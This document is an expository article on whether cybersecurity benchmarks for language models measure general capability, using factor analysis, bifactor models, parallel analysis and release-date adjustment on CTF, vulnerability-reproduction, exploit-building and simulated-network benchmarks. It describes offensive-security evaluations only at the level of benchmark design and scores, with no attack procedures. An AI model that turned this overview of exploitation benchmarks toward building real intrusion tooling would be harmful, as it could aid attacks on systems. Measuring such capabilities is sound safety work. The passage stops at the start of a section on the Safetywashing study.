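# Do cybersecurity benchmarks measure general capability in language models? Evidence from factor analyses, scaling laws and capability indices

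## What a loading measures and which security benchmarks could have one

Developers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, to compare large language models. Many benchmarks cover mathematics, science or programming. Others cover cybersecurity, and range from multiple-choice questions to exercises in which a model must break into a test system. The security results influence release decisions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes that model as the company's first to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability, and lists the extra safeguards OpenAI added as a result.

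A language model that beats another on one benchmark, such as mathematics, usually beats it on others, such as programming. Early in the twentieth century, Charles Spearman noticed a similar pattern in schoolchildren, who tended to do well in other subjects if they did well in one. Psychologists developed factor analysis to study this pattern, and researchers now apply it to language models. In cybersecurity, they can use it to estimate how much of a model's hacking score is predictable from its mathematics, science and coding scores. If nearly all of it is, a security benchmark adds little to what general benchmarks already show, and training that improves models in general should also make them better hackers. If a good part is not, security needs its own measurements and forecasts.

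### One dimension in a small table

A score matrix is a table with one row per model, one column per benchmark and a score in each cell. The matrix below uses invented scores, in percent. CTF stands for capture-the-flag, a hacking puzzle in which the solver proves success by recovering a hidden string.

| Model | Coding | Mathematics | Science | CTF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 20 | 45 | 20 |
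| B | 40 | 40 | 50 | 10 |
| C | 50 | 35 | 60 | 25 |
| D | 60 | 60 | 65 | 50 |
| E | 70 | 70 | 80 | 50 |

The columns have different averages and spreads, so the first step is to standardise each score by subtracting its column's mean and dividing by the column's standard deviation. Model E then scores 1.4, 1.4, 1.6 and 1.2 standard deviations above average across the four columns, and Model A scores 1.4, 1.4, 1.2 and 0.7 below. One number per model, roughly 1.4 for E and −1.2 for A, is enough to recover most of each row, which is what it means for one dimension to explain most of a matrix. The best weighted sum of these four columns captures 92% of their total variance. Researchers call the dimension a general factor when models that do better on one benchmark tend to do better on all of them.

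The CTF column fits worst. Model B beats model A on everything else but scores half as much on CTF. Predicting CTF from the average of the other three standardised columns, with which it has a correlation of 0.87, gives B a score of 22%, but its actual score is 10%. This 12-point gap is B's residual. It could reflect a real weakness at security or bad luck on a few puzzles, and the table isn't enough to tell which.

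The one-factor model writes each standardised score as

score = loading × general factor + unique part, or z = λg + u.

Here g is the model's position on the general factor, scaled to a variance of 1. The loading λ belongs to the benchmark and is the same for every model. The unique part u is whatever in the score g does not account for, and the method assumes that it has no correlation with g or with the unique parts of other benchmarks. Taking the variance of both sides gives

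Var(z) = λ²Var(g) + Var(u) + 2λCov(g, u).

Both z and g have a variance of 1 and the last term is zero, so 1 = λ² + Var(u). A benchmark with a loading of 0.90 therefore shares 0.81 of its variance with the general factor, and the remaining 0.19 is unique variance, Var(u). Under the same assumptions, λ is the correlation between the benchmark and the factor.

Nobody observes g directly, but if g is all that two benchmarks share, their correlation must equal the product of their loadings. Software can therefore estimate the loadings by searching for values whose products come closest to the correlations in the data. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, writes the same equation for language models and argues that the dominant factor in such data is largely a proxy for model size. Calling the factor "general" describes how scores move together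 without explaining why they do.

### Components, factors and how many to keep

Many papers on language models use principal component analysis (PCA) instead of factor analysis. PCA finds the weighted sums of benchmarks that capture the most total variance. It has no separate term for a benchmark's unique part; in Kearns's notation, it is the factor model with the error term set to zero. Preacher and MacCallum (2003) explain in *Repairing Tom Swift's Electric Factor Analysis Machine* that its components therefore mix shared variance with unique variance, including random error. If a benchmark's scores vary erratically because of a strict answer format, PCA includes that variation in its components as if it reflected ability.

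An extreme case makes the difference plain. Suppose that four benchmarks have nothing in common and all their correlations are zero. Factor analysis then has nothing to explain and finds no factor. PCA still returns a first component with 25% of the variance, because each column supplies a quarter of the total whatever it contains. de Winter and Dodou (2016), in *Common Factor Analysis versus Principal Component Analysis*, give the general relation for the tidy case of equal loadings and no sampling error, where p is the number of benchmarks per factor:

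component loading = √(λ² + (1 − λ²)/p).

With four benchmarks a true loading of 0.70 turns into 0.79. With twenty it turns into 0.72.

Methodologists disagree about whether the choice between PCA and factor analysis matters. de Winter and Dodou quote Arthur Jensen, known for his work on general intelligence, who often ran both on the same data and never found "more than an iota of difference". His experience is a fair guide to whether a general factor exists when there are many benchmarks with high loadings. It is a worse guide for cybersecurity, where the question is how much variance the general factor leaves unexplained. In the formula above, PCA shrinks the unique variance by a fraction of exactly 1/p. With four benchmarks, one with a true loading of 0.90 has a unique variance of 0.19, but PCA gives 0.14, which removes a quarter of the variance that a specific security skill might have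 explained.

The two methods also differ when a matrix has only one security benchmark. A common factor needs at least two benchmarks to determine its loadings, as de Winter and Dodou note, whereas PCA can produce a component that consists almost entirely of one. Factor analysis of a matrix with a single cyber benchmark can therefore estimate that benchmark's loading on the general factor, but it cannot identify a cyber factor. Any skill specific to security is included in the benchmark's unique variance, together with noise. A second principal component that consists mostly of the cyber benchmark is not evidence of such a skill either.

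The researcher also has to decide how many factors to keep. An old rule is to keep every component that explains more variance than a single benchmark contributes, which Preacher and MacCallum list among the common errors in applied work. Parallel analysis is a stricter method in which the researcher generates many tables of random numbers with the same number of rows and columns as the real one, measures their factors, and keeps only the real factors that are larger. Small tables produce large factors by chance. In random data with five rows and four columns, the first component often explains half of the variance or more, so the 92% in the invented matrix is weaker evidence than it first appears. Published matrices are bigger, and one factor usually dominates in them too. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied parallel analysis to 156 models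 and 10 benchmarks and kept a single factor, which explained 75% of the variance.

A cyber factor could exist despite such a result. A modest skill shared by two columns out of ten explains so little of the total variance that random data would easily match it, so parallel analysis would discard it.

### Looking for a cyber factor directly

A better-aimed tool is the bifactor model. Dunn and McCray (2020), in *The Place of the Bifactor Model in Confirmatory Factor Analysis Investigations*, describe it for language exams, where examiners want to know whether a grammar score adds anything to overall ability in the language. Every item loads on a general factor, and each group of items also loads on a factor of its own. The model forces all these factors to be uncorrelated with one another. For a security benchmark it reads

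score = λ × general factor + γ × cyber factor + unique part,

and the variances again add up to 1: λ² + γ² + unique variance.

Suppose two CTF benchmarks each load 0.90 on the general factor. If they shared nothing else, they would correlate at 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81. Suppose the observed correlation is instead 0.90. A cyber factor on which each benchmark loads 0.30 could explain the extra 0.09, since 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09. Each benchmark's variance would then be 0.81 general, 0.09 cyber and 0.10 unique. With only two security benchmarks, the equal cyber loadings are a guess, because loadings of 0.36 and 0.25 would fit equally well. A third security benchmark would help to settle them.

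Dunn and McCray compare this model with others. A correlated-factors model has no general factor, only separate but correlated factors for cyber, mathematics and so on. In a higher-order model, the general factor affects a benchmark only through the group factor, so general capability would raise a CTF score only by raising cyber skill. Dunn and McCray warn against choosing between the models on statistical fit alone.

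The bifactor model suits this question because it isolates what a group of benchmarks measures beyond general ability, but it makes the strong assumption that the factors are uncorrelated. *AI Cartography* (2026), which specifies a bifactor model for AI benchmark items with one specific factor per benchmark, acknowledges that capabilities are probably correlated in reality. If developers give their strongest models the most security training, security skill and general capability rise together, and a bifactor model assigns the overlap to the general factor. Language models can therefore have had a good deal of security training even if the analysis finds only a small cyber factor.

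### How much of the remainder could be noise

Preacher and MacCallum divide unique variance into specific variance, which is systematic and belongs to one benchmark, and random measurement error. Only the specific variance could reflect a distinct skill. Adachi (2022) points out in *Factor Analysis Procedures Revisited from the Comprehensive Model* that the usual form of factor analysis works with the sum of the two and does not separate them. Estimating the error therefore requires other information, such as repeated runs or the number of tasks in the benchmark.

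A CTF benchmark with 40 tasks and a loading of 0.90 has a unique variance of 0.19. If the tasks are a random draw from a large pool of which a model could solve half, the model's score has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 40) = 0.079, or about 8 points. If scores across the models in the matrix have a standard deviation of 20 points, this noise could make up (7.9 / 20)² = 0.16 of the column's variance. That would leave only 0.03 for any skill specific to the test.

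That 0.16 is an upper bound, and probably a loose one. All the models take the same 40 tasks, so an unusually hard set lowers every score but has much less effect on the gaps between models, and correlations depend only on those gaps. Tasks also differ in difficulty, which makes many outcomes predictable. A model that always solves 15 of the tasks, always fails another 15 and has even odds on the last 10 would still average 50%, but its score would vary between runs with a standard deviation of only 4 percentage points. If the other models were equally consistent, noise would account for 0.04 of the variance, and 0.15 would be specific.

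So a loading of 0.90 can go with almost no specific variance or with a fair amount, depending on how consistently the models score across reruns. Even the 0.15 of specific variance may not reflect security skill. A model may have seen some of the 40 puzzles in training, which would raise its score on every rerun but not on 40 new puzzles.

The spread between models matters as much as the number of tasks. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) tested eight models on 40 puzzles. Without hints, the best model solved seven (17.5%) and the worst solved two (5%). The standard deviation across the eight scores was about 4 percentage points, while the binomial standard error for a score near 10% is nearly 5. If the noise were as large as that bound, it would account for more than all the variance between models. The true noise was surely smaller, because difficulty decided most outcomes. No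 unaided model solved a puzzle that had taken the first human team more than 11 minutes, and most attempts at the quicker ones succeeded. Even so, any loading computed from these scores would have depended on a handful of puzzles.

The scoring rule can change the order of models in such a column. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Cybench* page lists task-by-task results for the same eight models, with partial credit for intermediate steps. OpenAI's o1-preview comes second there, ahead of GPT-4o, but it was behind GPT-4o in the count of puzzles fully solved.

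### The security benchmarks

Security tests for language models fall into four kinds: knowledge tests, CTF sets, vulnerability and exploit sets, and simulated networks.

In knowledge tests, the model answers questions and doesn't act on a system. WMDP-Cyber, the security part of a larger test of hazardous knowledge called the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, consists of four-option multiple-choice questions. CTI-Bench covers threat intelligence, which means describing and classifying attacks and attackers, and it includes short analysis tasks as well as multiple-choice questions. Each test has about two thousand questions or more, so task sampling adds an error of around one point at most. Guessing is a bigger problem, because a model that knows nothing about security still gets about a quarter of the four-option questions right, so the range below that score goes unused.

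The remaining kinds require action, usually by an agent, which is a model together with the prompts, tools and control code that let it run commands. Most entries below follow *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), in which the research group Epoch AI fitted about fifteen security benchmarks to a single scale, the Cyber ECI. The last column uses the same worst-case formula as the 40-task example.

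| Benchmark | Kind | Size | What earns credit | Largest task-sampling error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | CTF | 40 puzzles from 4 competitions | recovering the hidden string | 8 points |
| NYU CTF Bench | CTF | 400 items in the released matrix | recovering the hidden string | 2.5 points |
| CyberGym | vulnerability | 1,507 past flaws | reproducing a described flaw | 1.3 points |
| CVE-Bench | exploit | 40 web applications | reaching any one of eight set outcomes | 8 points |
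| ExploitBench | exploit | 41 flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine | share of 16 levels of control reached | 8 points |
| ExploitGym | exploit | 898 flaws in that engine, the Linux kernel and other programs | running code of one's own choice | 1.7 points |
| The Last Ones | simulated network | 32 steps | share of steps completed | no simple bound |

The figures for NYU CTF Bench come from Stanford AIMS Lab's *NYU CTF Bench* page, where 15 leaderboard submissions each have a score of 0 or 1 on every item. InterCode-CTF, another puzzle set in Epoch AI's collection, has the same form. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs a private CTF suite, which Epoch AI splits into four benchmarks by difficulty.

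The Last Ones, also from the institute, is a simulated intrusion into a corporate network, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. It has no simple error bound because its 32 steps must be completed in order. A model that fails early never reaches the later steps, so the 32 steps provide less information than 32 separate puzzles would.

Scores reported under the same benchmark name are not always comparable. Most results in the table are averages over single attempts, but OpenAI runs a filtered subset of NYU CTF Bench 16 times per puzzle and reports success within 12 tries. Allowing more tries moves every model's score closer to the maximum, which shrinks the differences between models that a loading depends on. OpenAI also runs CVE-Bench on only 34 of the 40 applications and withholds the description of the flaw.

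A "cyber" loading estimated from these benchmarks is mostly a loading for exploitation. Epoch AI distinguishes finding a flaw from building a working exploit for a known one, and most of the benchmarks in its collection measure the second. CyberGym, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, for example, all give the model a description of the flaw. As of June 2026, Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code, and only one benchmark in its collection was explicitly about defence.

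### Full columns and empty ones

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score as high as its flaws allow. A loading is a correlation, so it can be calculated only when scores differ. Suppose that an easy CTF set measures the same skill as the coding column of the invented matrix, but model A scores 70% on it and the other four models all score 100%. The correlation with coding is then 0.71. Squaring it gives 0.50, so half of the variance appears to be unique to the CTF set, although the set measures only coding skill. Without model A, the correlation would be undefined, because four equal scores have no variance. Preacher and MacCallum include nonlinear relationships in their list of errors that distort factor analyses. A ceiling is a severe case, and a floor has a similar effect at the low end of the scale.

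Models have reached the ceiling on Cybench. *Section 3*, a web summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that on 35 of the puzzles, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 89%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%, and both Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview scored 100%. Epoch AI considers CyberGym essentially saturated as well, and estimates that about 5% of its descriptions are too vague for any model to succeed. When Anthropic released Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026, it found no public exploit benchmark hard enough for the model, but ExploitBench and ExploitGym appeared within weeks.

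noze's *GPT-6 Astra* lists that model, which OpenAI released in September 2026, at 100% on ExploitBench and the other models at 78.5% or lower. MindFort's *How good is GPT-6 Astra for cybersecurity* describes the test as having 20 vulnerabilities, while Epoch AI counts 41, so the 100% may come from a different version. Either way, the scores still separate the models below Astra, and Astra scores only 39% on a newer ExploitBench set dated June to August 2026. ExploitGym is further from saturation. Astra leads with 42.4%, the next model has 30.4%, and the practical ceiling is probably near 65% because many of the flaws do not permit a full exploit. Anthropic also reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Claude Opus 5 on both benchmarks. Stanford AIMS Lab marks NYU CTF Bench as unsaturated, though the benchmark's 15 leaderboard submissions are weak evidence of how the strongest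 models would score.

The simulated networks are harder to classify. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that a version of Mythos cleared every network the UK institute had. But clearing a network once is easier than clearing it reliably, and Epoch AI records that Mythos Preview completed the harder one, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. CyScenarioBench, a similar test from the security company Irregular, had a floor problem in mid-2026. Mythos 5 completed 36.7% of its runs, while Meta's Muse Spark and Google's Gemini 3 Pro both scored zero, though their abilities may be very different. Scores can also vary by skill within one company's suite. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra averages 100% on single challenges in network attack and in vulnerability research, but 52% on evasion, where its predecessor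 scored 51%.

Saturation also depends on which models are in the matrix. Cybench no longer separates the best models of 2026, but its scores would vary enormously in a matrix that also included models from 2024. They would then correlate with almost anything else that improved over those two years, so Cybench's high loading would reflect the models' release dates as much as their hacking ability.

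### Three possible answers

The simplest answer is that a cyber score is general capability plus noise. Anthropic did not train Claude Opus 5 specifically for cyber tasks, and in the system card it takes roughly this view, attributing any security skill to general gains. If that holds across models, security benchmarks should have high loadings, run-to-run error should account for most of the remaining variance, and the correlation between two security benchmarks should be about equal to the product of their loadings.

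Another possibility is that security benchmarks measure general capability plus a coding or agent factor. The hands-on tests require a model to write code, work at a command line and keep a long task on course, as do many software-engineering tests that don't involve security. Security benchmarks would then correlate with one another, and with software benchmarks, more strongly than their general loadings predict. In a correlation matrix without coding and agent benchmarks, this factor would be indistinguishable from a cyber factor.

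Finally, cybersecurity may have its own specific variance. If so, the surplus correlation between security benchmarks would remain after coding and agent benchmarks are added to the model, and it would reappear on new tasks. Showing this requires several security benchmarks on which models' scores still vary, coding and agent benchmarks for the same models, and an estimate of the noise. The answer may also depend on the type of test. WMDP-Cyber is multiple-choice and involves no command line or long task, so an agent factor could raise scores on ExploitGym without affecting scores on WMDP-Cyber.

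## Factor and component analyses of general benchmark suites

The main factor analyses of language models use general suites, and the main benchmarks they name include no CTF or vulnerability benchmarks. They therefore cannot distinguish between these three answers, but they can show how large the general factor is, which kinds of benchmark depart from it, and how to test whether a group of benchmarks measures something beyond it.

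### The size of the first factor

Two early studies are now mostly of historical interest, because their models predate the agents now tested on CTF benchmarks. Burnell, Hao and colleagues analysed 29 models and 27 tasks in 2023 and found three factors. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models and 12 tests and found an average correlation of 0.73 between the tests. Zhu (2026) reports in *One Capability or Many?* that Ilić and Gignac's general factor had a correlation of about 0.6 with a model's number of parameters. Krakauer (2026) reports in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that the factor accounted for about 66% of the variance.

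Newer suites have an equally dominant first factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* analyzed ten benchmarks from the testing company Artificial Analysis and found one factor that explains 75% of the variance, calculated as the mean of the squared loadings. The loadings ranged from 0.768 for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, to 0.943 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Krakauer collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, but more than half of the model-benchmark pairs had no score. The main analysis therefore covers 19 models with complete scores on five tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and coding. The first principal component of those scores explains 90% of the variance.

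These percentages do not all have the same denominator. The 75% and the 90% are shares of total variance, whereas Kearns reports that the first factor has 72% of the shared variance, which is the part that all the extracted factors explain together and excludes unique variance. In Zhu's figures, three factors extracted from 12 benchmarks have sums of squared loadings of 7.79, 2.34 and 0.32. The first therefore has 7.79/10.45 = 74.5% of the shared variance, but only 7.79/12 = 65% of the total. If a researcher extracts a single factor, its share of the shared variance is 100% by construction.

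In *From Benchmarks to Skills*, Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025) scored 60 models on 44 language tasks. *AI Cartography* compares six possible factor structures for individual questions from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies PCA to the scores used to calculate its capability index.

| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Method | Factors kept | First factor's share | Security benchmarks |
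|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | factor analysis, parallel analysis | 1 | 75% of total | none |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | PCA | 1 | 90% of total | none |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 subtasks of one benchmark | factor analysis, parallel analysis | 5 | 72% of shared | none |
| *AI Cartography* | over 4,000 | 6 | comparison of preset structures | 1 general, 6 specific | – | none |
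| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | factor analysis, eigenvalue rule | 8 | – | none among the tasks that define the factors |
| Epoch AI | those with 8 or more scores | part of a set of 39 | PCA, parallel analysis | 1, plus a borderline second | about half of total | none among the top weights |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | factor analysis, parallel analysis | 1 | 79% of total (first component) | none |

The table contains no loading for a CTF or vulnerability benchmark.

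### Why the number of factors varies

The counts run from one to eight partly because researchers use different rules for keeping factors. Maimon and colleagues keep every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, meaning it captures more variance than one standardised benchmark has, and also require the factors to explain 85% of the variance together. Preacher and MacCallum list the old eigenvalue rule among the common errors. Different rules can also give different counts for the same data. For Zhu's 96 models, parallel analysis gives one factor, while a criterion that weighs a factor model's fit against its number of parameters gives four.

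Maimon and colleagues also require their factors to be uncorrelated. Zhu points out that rotating factors under this constraint spreads the general variance over several axes, so no single factor can capture it. Finding eight factors with names such as "long-document comprehension" is therefore compatible with a strong general factor. Choosing PCA or factor analysis also affected the results substantially, contrary to Jensen's experience. Rankings of the 60 models on matching dimensions correlated at only 0.49 to 0.73 between the two methods, and several principal components depended on a single task.

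The number of models also matters, because the random-data eigenvalues used as thresholds in parallel analysis shrink as models are added. For a table of random numbers with n rows and p columns, the largest eigenvalue is close to (1 + √(p/n))². That gives 1.83 for Zhu's table, where simulation put the threshold at 1.79, and about 1.14 for Kearns's. A second factor with an eigenvalue of 1.3 would therefore pass the threshold in Kearns's table but not in Zhu's. The threshold for Kearns's table is probably too low, though. *AI Cartography* notes that many entries on the same leaderboard are fine-tuned, merged or compressed versions of a few base models, so 4,000 rows amount to far fewer independent observations.

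The tests and their scales differ as well. Kearns uses 19 short reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, such as detecting sarcasm or working out who is lying, and models with under 1 billion to over 140 billion parameters. Some pairs of tasks correlate at 0.93 and others at 0.11. When the scores were transformed to stretch out differences near the guessing level and the ceiling, the first factor's share of the shared variance fell from 72% to 41%, and another factor accounted for 37%. A similar transformation of Zhu's data raised the first factor's share from 74.5% to 91.8%. Since many CTF scores are near 0% or 100%, a security benchmark's loading could depend heavily on how the scores are scaled.

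*AI Cartography* judges factor structures partly by how well they predict held-out answers. The measure is the probability that a correct answer gets a higher prediction than an incorrect one, so guessing scores 0.50. A single general factor reached 0.90, and the bifactor model reached 0.95. Six uncorrelated factors also reached 0.95, but with a slightly larger average error. When the specific factors were allowed to correlate, the conventional index of fit improved but the predictive score fell to 0.77, which supports Dunn and McCray's warning against choosing a model on fit alone. The general factor accounts for most of the predictive accuracy, and the benchmark-specific factors add a little. Even if the data included a CTF benchmark, this design would not reveal a skill that security tests share, because each specific factor belongs to one benchmark.

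### Removing the effect of release date

These matrices mix older and newer models, so release dates can inflate their correlations, as they would for Cybench. If two benchmarks each correlate at 0.90 with release date and are otherwise unrelated, they will correlate with each other at 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81.

Date adjustment deals with this by predicting each benchmark's scores from release date, subtracting the prediction, and looking for factors in what remains. Suppose that two benchmarks correlate at 0.80 with each other and at 0.70 each with date. Date predicts 0.70² = 0.49 of each benchmark's variance, leaving 0.51. It also accounts for 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49 of the correlation between them, leaving 0.31. The correlation after adjustment, called the partial correlation, is

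(0.80 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.31 / 0.51 ≈ 0.61.

If one factor explains the whole relationship and both benchmarks load on it equally, each loading falls from √0.80 = 0.89 to √0.61 = 0.78. The unique share of each benchmark's variance rises from 20% to 39% because total variance has fallen to 0.51 while unique variance is still 0.20 (39% of 0.51).

Such adjustments usually weaken the general factor without removing it. Krakauer found that a time trend explained between 47% and 72% of the variance in each of the five benchmarks, and that removing it reduced the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%. Kearns adjusted for parameter count instead of date, and the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. In Zhu's data, the first factor's share of shared variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. This drop of 14.9 percentage points is a very imprecise estimate, with a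 95% interval from −5.3 to 32.7 that includes zero. Keeping only one configuration of each base model raises the estimate to 24.1 points.

Adjusting for release date also removes real progress. Later models have better training data and methods, and if these improve both hacking and mathematics, the adjusted scores will understate the connection between the two. The unadjusted relationship is more useful for forecasting whether next year's models will be better hackers, and the adjusted one for comparing two models released in the same month.

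The adjustments by Krakauer and Zhu fit a straight line through time, which is also a problem for security benchmarks. Scores on a hard exploit benchmark may stay near zero for two years and then rise steeply, and a straight line would leave much of that rise in the data. Another benchmark whose scores rose steeply at the same time would still correlate with it after adjustment.

### The component that ranks Claude models highest

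Epoch AI looked for a pattern in the variation that the general factor leaves unexplained. It kept benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and used the best score where a model had several reasoning settings. It then filled in each missing score with a weighted average from the five most similar models and ran PCA.

The twelve benchmarks that contribute most to the first component have similar positive weights, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The component captured about half the variance, well below the share in most of the other studies, possibly because this suite is more varied and includes video, computer use and games. Filling in the empty cells may have raised this share, since values borrowed from similar models tend to fit the general pattern. If a security benchmark had only a few real scores, much of its apparent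 loading would come from these filled-in values.

A second component was only borderline significant in the parallel analysis. Its largest positive weights are for The Agent Company (0.42), which simulates office work, two tests of operating a computer (0.37 and 0.35) and a factory-building game (0.33). Its largest negative weights are for two vision tests (−0.35 and −0.28) and the hardest tier of FrontierMath (−0.26). The five models that score highest on this component are all Anthropic's, from Claude Sonnet 3.5 to Claude Opus 4, and the five lowest are all OpenAI's, including GPT-5. GPT-5's low score means that it was less good at agentic tasks than its general level would suggest, not that it was bad at them.

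Epoch AI called the component "Claudiness" and thinks it reflects Anthropic's priorities. That seems reasonable, but a company's successive models resemble one another, so five Claude models are weaker evidence than five unrelated models would be. The pattern also comes from models released in 2024 and 2025, and both companies' priorities may have changed since.

Krakauer instead subtracted the first component from scores on five benchmarks and correlated the residuals. The residuals for competition mathematics and graduate-level science correlated at 0.59, and those for school arithmetic and coding at 0.53. Seven of the ten pairs had negative correlations and the average across all ten was −0.24, which Krakauer interprets as specialisation hidden beneath the general factor. Most of that negative average follows from the method. When the first component weights five benchmarks almost equally,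 each model's residuals must add up to nearly zero, so a high residual on one benchmark requires lower ones on others. If the residuals also have equal variances, their average correlation must be about −1/(5 − 1) = −0.25. The positive correlations are therefore more informative. A negative residual correlation between a CTF benchmark and a mathematics benchmark would not, on its own, show that training for one harms performance on the other.

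### Where a CTF column would fall

With no CTF benchmark in the data, coding and agent benchmarks are the best guide, since CTF puzzles draw on both skills. In the 156-model study, two coding benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and SciCode, loaded 0.926 and 0.922 on the general factor. Terminal-Bench, which sets tasks at a command line, loaded 0.834, and τ-Bench, which tests agents that use tools, loaded 0.818. Unique variance is therefore about 0.15 for the coding benchmarks but 0.30 and 0.33 for the agent benchmarks.

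A CTF benchmark might resemble Terminal-Bench, with a general-factor loading in the 0.80s and more unique variance than an ordinary coding test. This is an analogy, and some of the extra unique variance in agent benchmarks could be noise. If a CTF benchmark loaded 0.83 and shared only general capability with Terminal-Bench, which loads 0.834, the two would correlate at 0.83 × 0.834 = 0.69. A clearly higher correlation would suggest that they also share an agent skill.

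It is less clear what weight CTFs would have on Epoch AI's second component. The component's agentic side suggests a positive weight, but the agent tests at the top of the list involve office software, computer screens and a game. SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix bugs in real software, has a weight of 0.23 on the first component and is not among the main contributors to the second. A CTF benchmark that mostly tests programming could likewise have a weight near zero on the second component. If Epoch AI's matrix included a security benchmark, its weight was too small to make either component's list of main contributors. Sparse scores could explain a small weight just as well as a lack of shared skill could.

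### Deep and contingent explanations

Epoch AI offers two explanations for why one dimension dominates. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and a developer who increases it improves the model at everything. In a "contingent" world, many separate abilities each need their own training, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. The benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

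AlphaGo fits the contingent picture, since it was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. Early language models fit the deep picture, because they learned to predict the next word of ordinary web text and overtook specialised systems on many language tasks. Epoch AI counts the Claude-linked component as a little evidence for the contingent picture, since Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. It finds developers' heavy spending on specialised training data more persuasive, though it accepts that such training might also improve performance on other tasks.

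The distinction matters more for hacking than for most skills. In a deep world, models will get better at hacking as they improve generally, even if their developer avoids all security training. In a contingent world, security scores keep up with general capability only while developers keep training for security, so a developer could limit those scores by omitting that training. A CTF loading of 0.90 is compatible with either world, because it describes models as developers have actually trained them.

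If one company trained for security much harder than its competitors, its models would have high residuals on every security benchmark. A cyber factor might then appear that mostly distinguished that company's models from others, much as Claudiness does. Such a factor would count against a purely deep world, but it could vanish once the other companies caught up.

Epoch AI suggests testing the two explanations by checking whether scores on an unusual benchmark that models weren't trained on still follow the general dimension. This is hard to do because outsiders don't know what the training data contain. CTF sets made from past competitions are poor candidates, because the training data may include the solutions.

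### Testing for a separate domain

The fullest test of a suspected domain concerns economic benchmarks. Zhu used Artificial Analysis scores from July 2026 to examine whether four tests of work-like tasks measure something that eight others do not. The four are GDPval (which compares the quality of professional work), Terminal-Bench v2.1, and two tests in which agents use tools to handle customer requests. The complete matrix has 96 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting. Zhu fixed the hypotheses and thresholds before collecting the data.

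In the structural test, the economic benchmarks did not form their own factor after date adjustment. Parallel analysis kept only one factor before and after adjustment, and in the unadjusted data the second eigenvalue was 0.91, below the threshold of 1.57. When Zhu extracted three factors anyway, all four economic benchmarks loaded mainly on the same one. But a harder version of Terminal-Bench, which Zhu had classified as scientific coding, loaded 0.82 on that factor and a general-knowledge test loaded 0.69, both higher than the two customer-service tests (0.54 and 0.50). The factor looks more like agentic work than economic value, and CTF benchmarks might well load on it too.

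The predictive test compares two ways of predicting scores on a hidden benchmark from scores on the other eleven. One uses the average of the eleven, and the other uses three factors extracted from them. Both are tested on models that were not used to fit them. Across the four economic benchmarks, the average explained 77% of the variance and the three factors explained 81%. Using the factors instead of the average reduced mean squared error on the standardised scores by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055) from about 0.22, a reduction of roughly a sixth.

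Several factors predicted economic scores better than a single factor did, although the economic benchmarks had no factor of their own. The gain was not specific to those benchmarks, since using several factors also improved predictions for the other eight by an average of 0.048. The suite contains more than one dimension of useful information, and this information helps predict economic and other scores alike. The gain appeared with two linear prediction methods, but several factors predicted worse than one with two methods based on decision trees, which were less accurate overall.

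For cybersecurity, the structural test would be unlikely to detect a separate factor in a matrix this small. Suppose Zhu's matrix included two CTF benchmarks, each with a general loading of 0.90. The general factor would leave 0.19 of each benchmark's variance unexplained. Even if the two benchmarks shared all of that variance, their cyber factor would have an eigenvalue of only 0.38, below the threshold of 1.57. It would take nine such benchmarks to pass the threshold.

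In the predictive test, Zhu kept the other economic benchmarks among the predictors throughout, but describes withholding the whole group as a sharper test. A researcher could apply this to security by first predicting a CTF benchmark from general, coding and agent benchmarks alone, then adding a second CTF benchmark to the predictors. If the error falls, the two CTF benchmarks share something that the other benchmarks lack.

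In the bifactor example with general loadings of 0.90 and cyber loadings of 0.30, predicting one CTF benchmark from perfect knowledge of general capability leaves an error of 0.19. The two CTF benchmarks share a further covariance of 0.09 through the cyber factor, so adding one to the prediction of the other reduces the error by 0.09² / 0.19 = 0.043. Zhu could distinguish a slightly smaller gain, 0.037, from zero with 96 configurations and four target benchmarks. A cyber skill too small to find with parallel analysis could therefore still be detected from predictions, if about a hundred models had scores on both CTF benchmarks and on a good set of coding and agent tests.

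## Correlations of security-knowledge tests with general capability and with each other

General benchmark suites mostly leave out cybersecurity, but security-knowledge tests take few resources to run, and two studies have each given them to a panel of models. One compares WMDP-Cyber with a general capability score, and the other compares 23 security tasks with one another.

### WMDP-Cyber against a general score

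*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) examined whether AI safety benchmarks measure anything besides general capability. If a safety benchmark mostly tracks capability, a developer can train a larger model and present the better score as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. They tested benchmarks of bias, truthfulness, resistance to attack and hazardous knowledge, the last including WMDP-Cyber.

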